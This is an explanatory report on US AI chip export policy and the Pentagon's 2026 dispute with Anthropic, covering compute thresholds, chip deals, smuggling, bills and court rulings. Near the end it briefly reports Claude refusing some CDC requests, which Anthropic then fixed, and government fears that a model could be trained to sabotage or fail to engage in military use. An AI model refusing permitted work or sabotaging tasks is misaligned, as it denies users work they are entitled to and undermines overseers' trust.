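The rule also created a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the training data did not. BIS would by default refuse licences to export these weights to most of the world, reasoning that a single leak could be enough to spread a model permanently.

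The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips covered by American export law. An Indian company that trained a large enough closed model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to store the weights in Brazil, and BIS would normally have refused.

The rule had three large exceptions. It placed no new restrictions on using models over the internet. Companies based in the United States or an allied country could show controlled weights to their foreign employees. Open-weight models were also exempt, so a developer could publish weights that it could not send to a customer in Warsaw without security checks. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks.

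The threshold could also rise. If an open-weight model was more capable than a closed model above 10^26, the closed model was no longer controlled, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. BIS left the comparison to the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body at the time. The strength of the American control therefore depended partly on which models foreign companies, including Chinese ones, published.

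### Federal land for data centres

The third document, Executive Order 14141, came a day after the Diffusion Rule took effect. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three federal sites and lease them to companies for frontier AI data centres. The companies would pay for construction and supply enough new clean power to match the data centres' electricity use. They would also have to meet security standards and assess the national security implications of the models they trained there.

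The government could have used these leases to set conditions on training inside the United States, where export law gave it little authority. A company that disliked the conditions could still have built on private land. Trump revoked the order in July 2025 but kept the idea of putting data centres on federal land.

### Objections and replies

On the day the rule came out, Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, complained that officials had drafted its more than 200 pages in secret and that it would weaken American companies without making the country safer. Oracle, which sells cloud computing, had already warned that the caps would hand most of the world market to Chinese suppliers. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the security conditions but wanted the numerical limits removed, arguing that customers in countries such as Poland and Switzerland could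 not plan around a supply that the US government might cut off.

Allies objected to how the rule ranked them. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group. The European Commission said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy chips without limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied to several of these points in the text of the rule. It argued that the exception for small orders would leave ordinary trade unaffected and that foreign customers could use the best models online. Governments could double their national cap by giving security assurances. BIS published allowances for the years up to 2027 to help companies plan. It also exempted shipments to private companies that make or store chips, to avoid disrupting the supply chain, and delayed most compliance requirements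 for four months while it took comments.

These replies answer the complaint about small buyers fairly well. They are less convincing for Poland, whose companies share a single market with German companies that faced no cap. Both sides were guessing about China. Chinese chip makers could not fully supply their own market in 2025, so buyers had few alternatives in the short run, but a cap that lasted for years would have given them a reason to look for other suppliers.

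Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported the rule and asked the new administration to keep and tighten it. Anthropic builds models and does not sell chips, so it stood to lose less from the caps than Nvidia or Oracle, and the caps would have held back some of its foreign competitors.

Finkle's complaint about process had some merit. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, and BIS put the rule into effect before the comment period had begun. A company that BIS refused could appeal to a senior official in the same department. But the rule stated its quotas as exact TPP figures, so a company could work out in advance how they applied to it, which was more notice than the commissioners who ran atomic energy after 1946 ever gave anyone.

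### Rescinded or only unenforced?

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised to publish a formal notice in the Federal Register and later issue a replacement. The Trump administration then turned to selling chips through deals with individual countries and companies.

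Lawyers have since described the rule's status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded in May 2025. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (June 2026) refers only to a policy of non-enforcement.

Mayer Brown's description is the accurate one for that period, because an agency normally has to publish a new rule, not just a press release, to remove an old one from the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had listed the rescission as a planned action in its spring agenda. Yet Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740*, a copy of the export regulations from August 2026, still includes the three licence exceptions that the Diffusion Rule created. BIS removed the control on weights only with its rule of November 2026.

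For about a year and a half, the government let companies violate a published regulation. Officials could have started enforcing the rule without issuing a new one, but they seem to have regarded it as dead. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it relied on other powers. Because the rule was never enforced, there is no evidence on whether its caps would have slowed China or driven away customers.

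### Does 10^26 still mark the frontier?

Both the 2023 order and the control on weights used the number of operations in a training run as a rough measure of how capable the model would be. BIS called this a "reasonable proxy" and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. In the same month, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that AI laws relied too heavily on the scale of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Companies were already getting better results by letting models reason for longer when they answer, which uses computation that does not count as training.

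In March 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26 FLOP model. It had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Anthropic said future models would be much bigger.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and often far fewer. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low counts to better algorithms and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run.

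The claim covers only "most" models, so the largest could be exceptions. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results on tasks. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more compute, and guesses about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. If Nesov is right, the weights control would have covered the strongest Claude models of 2026 but missed many that were nearly as strong.

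BIS greatly overestimated how fast training runs would grow. Its allowance for an approved national operator at the end of 2026 equals about 270,000 H100s, a cluster BIS expected to be a year behind the frontier. At 40 per cent of full speed, that cluster could perform about 8 × 10^26 operations in three months. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released needed less than an eighth as many. By the same arithmetic, a middle-group country with Anthropic's methods could have trained one of those models in under two months within its ordinary national cap.

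Lowering the compute threshold would be only a temporary fix if algorithms keep improving, and it would also cover weaker models from smaller companies. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to 机器之心. The EU already uses that figure.

Other measures also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored lower on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index (137, against 149 for o3).

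Testing a finished model is more direct than using a compute threshold, but officials then have to rely on evidence that the developer controls. The evaluation group METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Developers also set their compute budgets before training begins, so officials can use a compute threshold to learn about a model months before anyone can test it. This is a good reason to keep compute as a trigger for reports, as in the 2023 order, even if it no longer works well for deciding which weights are too dangerous to export.

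The case for the chip caps is somewhat stronger than the case for the threshold. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A country limited to 50,000 H100s could copy a known training method, but it would probably struggle to discover the next one. How long countries with more compute keep that advantage depends on how well the leading companies keep their methods secret, which the Diffusion Rule did little to address.

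## Chip sales by deal and public stakes in AI companies, 2025 to 2026

After the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule's caps in May 2025, it set no new general limit on chip exports for eighteen months. Older licence requirements for China, the Gulf and some other countries stayed in force, so officials reviewed the largest sales one at a time, often approving them in return for money or security promises. In August 2025 the government also took a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and by mid-2026 it was discussing taking stakes in AI developers.

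| Sale | Quantity | What the United States asked for | Legal form | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 chips to China, August 2025 | None published | 15% of revenue | Export licences; no published rule for the payment | The H200 deal has overtaken it |
| H200-class chips to China, December 2025 | 879,000 approvals by May 2026 | 25% tariff, US testing, priority for US orders | Export rule of January 2026 and an import tariff | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
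| Chips to the United Arab Emirates | Up to 35,000 for the company G42, then licence-free access | Security and reporting; distance from Chinese suppliers | Licence, then an export rule of July 2026 | In force; G42 faces a deadline of April 6, 2027 |
| Chips to Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 for the company Humain | Security and reporting, on undisclosed terms | Licence | In force; BIS can revoke it |

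### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

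This payment had an obvious legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. But the two companies wanted the sales, so they had little reason to sue, and anyone else would have struggled to show a court that the payment had harmed them. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

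In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is between six and seven times as powerful as the H20 by the TPP measure. The government's share rose to 25 per cent, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*. Officials also found a sounder way to collect it this time. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and could go straight to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security offered case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and it required an American laboratory to test a sample of every shipment first. The chips therefore had to enter the United States, where they faced a 25 per cent import tariff, as Financial Express reports in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The testing confirms that the chips are no faster than the seller claims, and bringing them in for it also lets the president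 tax them under a 1962 law on imports and national security.

Sellers must also certify that the exports will not delay any American order, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half their shipments of the same product to American users. Buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS can still refuse a seller that meets every condition, because it has published no standard for how many chips are too many.

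From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million of these chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter. The figures come from licence files that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (The Straits Times, 2026). BIS's approvals for China in those six months were at least 17 times the Diffusion Rule's ordinary three-year cap for a country like Poland.

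The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called their share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The department replied that its January rule added significant security requirements. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

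In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the approved H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). China was restricting its own companies' purchases, and ByteDance and Tencent got the first deliveries only in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter ending October 25, but said in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

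Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had sold them all in that quarter, it would have received only $4,000 for each, a small fraction of the normal price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the revenue, or the figure is too high.

### The Gulf approvals

The Gulf states have cheap energy, land and large state investment funds, and they want to host data centres for customers around the world. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each for G42, in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. According to Profit by Pakistan Today's *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms* (2025), the Emirati side had reportedly replaced Chinese-developed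 systems, removed Chinese staff and sold related holdings. Saudi Arabia's safeguards remained secret. On a state visit the same week as the approvals, the Saudi crown prince raised a pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion. The new figure is close to the kingdom's annual economic output, so it is probably an ambition.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule from July 2026, placed the country in a group of close American allies. Emirati government agencies, G42, the related company Core42 and eight American companies can now receive advanced chips without a licence. Everyone else must apply, and BIS judges each applicant on security, foreign policy and its compliance record. BIS also said in the rule that it intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund.

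The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. Anthropic is not on the list. It may have had no plans to build in the UAE, but outsiders can't easily tell from a list of names whether a company was left out for commercial or political reasons.

G42 and Core42 keep their status after April 6, 2027 only if they have become "U.S. companies" or BIS approves them again. The rule leaves open whether becoming a U.S. company means moving their headquarters, finding an American parent or changing their shareholders, as EnterpriseAM points out in *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). June Park, a political economist it interviewed, expects the ambiguity to last as long as Washington sees a commercial benefit and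 no evidence of risk.

Humain has only a licence, which BIS can revoke for a particular product or user. It expects to need 400,000 chips over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. That is more than ten times the number in its first approval. In October 2026 Humain announced plans for another 27,000 chips, most of them due from mid-2027, and set aside more than half of the new capacity for an unnamed American customer. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that the later part of the plan still depends on final agreements.

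An Abu Dhabi investment company also bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million deal. Democrats in Congress have asked whether this influenced the chip approvals. The purchase does not prove that it did, but when officials decide case by case and keep much of their reasoning private, they have little evidence to answer the question.

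The conditions mostly aimed to keep chips away from China, but the first serious damage to a large American data centre operator in the region came from strikes during the war with Iran. The strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centre zones in the Emirates in March 2026, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore data that had been stored in only one of them.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

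Nobody keeps statistics on chip smuggling, so every estimate relies on cases that were discovered. Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Together, those transactions total at least $800 million, or about 27,000 chips at $30,000 apiece. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, Asianet Newsable reports in *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If prosecutors are right, that case alone was larger than the minimum for all eight networks.

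Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to combine public reports with assumptions about unreported deals.

BIS approved legal sales of about six times that median in half a year. But smugglers matter more than the numbers suggest, because they can supply the newer Blackwell chips that BIS will not license for China.

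There is less evidence on rentals, and it comes mainly from leaked contracts, such as INF Tech's in Indonesia. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December 2026 that cloud providers that had planned to sell to Chinese customers were largely finding other buyers, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. This suggests the planned rentals were substantial, but Kress gave no figure.

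The November 2026 rule on remote access may produce better data. Data centres that already rent more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must also collect records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide them, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about any restricted use.

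The rule also gives BIS leverage over past deals. Holland & Knight notes that BIS now says its older ban on supplying chips "for an entity" based in China always covered some rentals, including those where the main remote user was a Chinese company. BIS tells companies that read the ban more narrowly to report themselves, though its own earlier advice on rentals encouraged that reading.

### Bills on tracking and on American buyers

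Congress has been trying to take some of these decisions away from the executive. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block individual chip licences. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a complaint that it would handicap the president. The bill would now also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

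On December 3, 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, along with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the defence act has passed every year for half a century. None of the three bills is law yet.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted. The department could choose inspections, company declarations or "ping" location checks. In a ping check, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The check can show that a chip has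 moved from Malaysia to China, but not who is renting it in Malaysia.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such tracking "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, but on November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its chip-location software, which makes the association's objection hard to sustain.

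The details could still weaken the bill. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version called for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones. A smuggler who knows the inspection date can borrow chips for the day. Rehman also notes that the bill gave the department up to a year to require any mechanism.

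The Gain AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to US companies before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the previous year's defence act. None of the three measures attached to the current defence bill appears to revive it. The H200 rule gives American orders priority over one class of exports, but BIS could withdraw it without congressional approval.

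### Compute inside the United States

The US government does not decide how many chips private companies such as OpenAI or Google may buy, or how they divide them between training and serving customers. In an emergency, it could probably use the Defense Production Act for something closer to rationing, but it has not used the Act to divide up AI chips.

Officials can influence how quickly and where companies build. After revoking Biden's order on federal sites, Trump told agencies in July 2025 to offer suitable land and speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The Energy Department picked the Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River sites, all of which began in the atomic programme. In October the energy secretary asked the federal power regulator for rules to connect large users to the grid faster. A company that gets land, a permit and a grid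 connection a year before its rivals has an advantage, though it still has to buy its own chips.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, comes closer to government allocation of compute. It directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. The department decides who may use the machines it controls, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia have signed agreements to work with it. These agreements give the companies a reason to stay on good terms with the department, but they don't affect the companies' own data centres.

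### Shares in Intel and perhaps in OpenAI

In August 2025 the US government took about 10 per cent of Intel, paying with grants it had already promised the company for chip factories and secure production. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By June 2026 the stake's value had grown from about $10 billion to about $50 billion, according to Reuters columnist Mike Dolan.

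Officials also held early talks with AI companies about giving the government shares voluntarily. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took part, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed a 5 per cent stake. No price, voting rights or other terms have reportedly been agreed.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take 50 per cent of each big AI company and put the shares in a public fund. He argues that these companies built their models from humanity's writing and ideas, so the public should share the profits and have a say in the technology's future. Trump said he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. They differ much more on control, because a 50 per cent voting stake could let the government choose directors and, through them, decide which models a company releases.

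### What the deals bought and the conflict they create

A deal can win concessions that a general rule cannot. G42 reportedly cut its ties to Chinese suppliers to get American chips, and Washington can more easily threaten to withdraw access it granted as a favour than access a buyer has by right. Kessler defended the H200 sales by saying they would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that earlier bans had spurred on Chinese chipmakers. Chip sales can also raise public revenue. If the 25 per cent tariff had applied to all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales, the Treasury would have collected about $600 million in one quarter.

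The claim that deals are faster has less support. The United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework with Washington in May 2025, then waited 14 months for the rule implementing it. Washington's leverage over China was also limited, because the Chinese government did not want its companies to buy the chips and so had little to lose if sales stopped.

A harder problem is that the deals give the government a financial stake in its own licensing decisions. It now licenses Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China, taxes those sales and owns part of Intel, which competes with both. A strict licensing decision reduces tariff revenue but may help Intel. The revenue alone is unlikely to sway anyone, since $600 million is less than 0.01 per cent of annual federal spending. A president who has announced a deal in person has a stronger reason to want it to succeed. Representative Gregory Meeks said in July 2026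 that Trump had turned export controls into a "bargaining chip" with China, as Shepardson and Freifeld report.

OpenAI could become a clearer case than any of the chipmakers. It already has licence-free access to chips for its Emirati data centres, and the US government can review its models before release and buy them afterwards. If the government also owned 5 per cent of OpenAI, the same administration would profit from the company's growth while judging whether its rivals' models were safe to release. The company might gain as much from this arrangement as the government. Kalash warns that giving up a small stake could protect a company politically and cost it less than an antitrust case or strict liability rules.

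The government can also influence a company through the people who run it. When Huang lost his post at Nvidia for 11 days in November 2026 over a personal scandal, Trump lobbied for his return. The US government has announced no stake in Nvidia, but it decides where the company may sell its best products, so the board has to take the president's requests seriously.

The strongest check so far has come from Congress. The Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to give licence files to the chair or senior opposition member of the relevant committee on request, according to Rep. Meeks's office. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House committee, used his powers under the act to publish the H200 approvals of his own party's administration. He published them about six months after the last approval, which was too late to stop any licence but in time for the debate on the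 defence act.

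## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

In early 2026 the US government tried to control how a frontier model could be used through its purchasing terms. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. The Pentagon threatened to compel the company under one law, then excluded it under two others. Two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon acted legally.

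### "All lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms than the commercial one. Officials could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon seemed content with these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

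That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction before Claude went onto GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Anthropic dropped most but kept the two exceptions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which turned the demand on Anthropic into a general policy.

Anthropic had a different reason for each exception. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons unsupervised. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency can buy location records from data brokers, and a model could combine them with other records to profile almost anyone. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons either, and the Pentagon's main limit on them is its own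 directive, which it can rewrite. Because of these gaps, a promise to stay within the law gave Anthropic less assurance than it might seem to.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

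On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

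### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never carried out this threat, so no court has ruled on it. If Anthropic had been short of computing capacity, the Pentagon could probably have used the act's priority power to make it serve the military before its commercial customers. But Anthropic was already willing to sell, so using that power would not have settled the dispute.

The Pentagon would have had more difficulty forcing new contract terms on Anthropic. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier refuse a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two exceptions were regular terms because every version of its military usage policy had included them. The Pentagon could have replied that the regulation concerns matters like price and payment, or relied on the president's separate power to allocate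 materials, services and facilities, which is worded more broadly. It is unclear which side would have won.

The Pentagon would have had the weakest case for ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude. A supplier may refuse an order for something it does not supply, and a model trained to accept tasks that Claude refuses is arguably a new product. Forcing engineers to write it would also raise free-speech questions. But the Pentagon may not have needed retraining, because the two limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

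### What a supply-chain-risk designation does

A designation lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Hegseth used two laws, and differences between them later decided the court cases. The account of the 2018 law here follows *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit).

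| | 2011 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the agency must find | That exclusion is necessary and milder measures are not reasonably available | The same |
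| Safeguards | Risk assessment and notice to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay in an emergency |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld, September 25, 2026 |

Neither law stops a defence contractor from using Claude in work that has nothing to do with the government. Hegseth's announcement went much further, and the government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for going beyond the two laws. By then more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

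Using the label on an American company was new. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes it as historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Congress had in mind suppliers who hide malicious code in their products, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and written them into its contracts.

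### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on nearly every claim on August 27. She held that the 2011 law applies to covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by "stubbornly" insisting on contract terms.

The government's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale came from a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version first. The government then abandoned this claim and argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version instead. The Pentagon's regulations required the under secretary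 for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. Nobody recorded which milder measures the department had considered.

Judge Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought the government's fear of sabotage was hard to believe because Hegseth had threatened to use a law meant for essential suppliers and Michael had kept negotiating after the designation. In April, according to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

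Her order leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. It forbids the wider punishment.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it declined to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

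Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic did so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought the law concerned its conduct rather than its motives. They also said they had "no quarrel" with the California case, which depended on a narrower law.

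The two courts disagreed about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's point that Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025 while the Pentagon kept expanding its business with the company. The Pentagon acted only after Amodei's final refusal, so Katsas concluded that the refusal was the cause. His argument is good, but it is hard to reconcile with what the government told Judge Lin. Its lawyers said they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Signing the contract would not have removed that risk.

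The majority's main factual point was that Anthropic could train a contractual restriction into Claude, so that a defence system running on it might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic could do this to a future model, but not to one already in use. The Pentagon could test each new version before deploying it, but tests can miss rare failures. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

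The incidents the court cited are weaker support. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

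Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so all of them would seem to meet the majority's definition. The main remaining limit is that exclusion must be necessary and no milder measure would work, but the majority gave Hegseth considerable latitude on both.

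On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on November 18 the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, the court had not decided. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

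Until then the designation under the 2018 law stands, and Anthropic's California victory does little for defence contractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government "only had to win once". Court review was also slow. On March 5 the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and that period ended around September 1, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

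### OpenAI's contract and the government-wide terms

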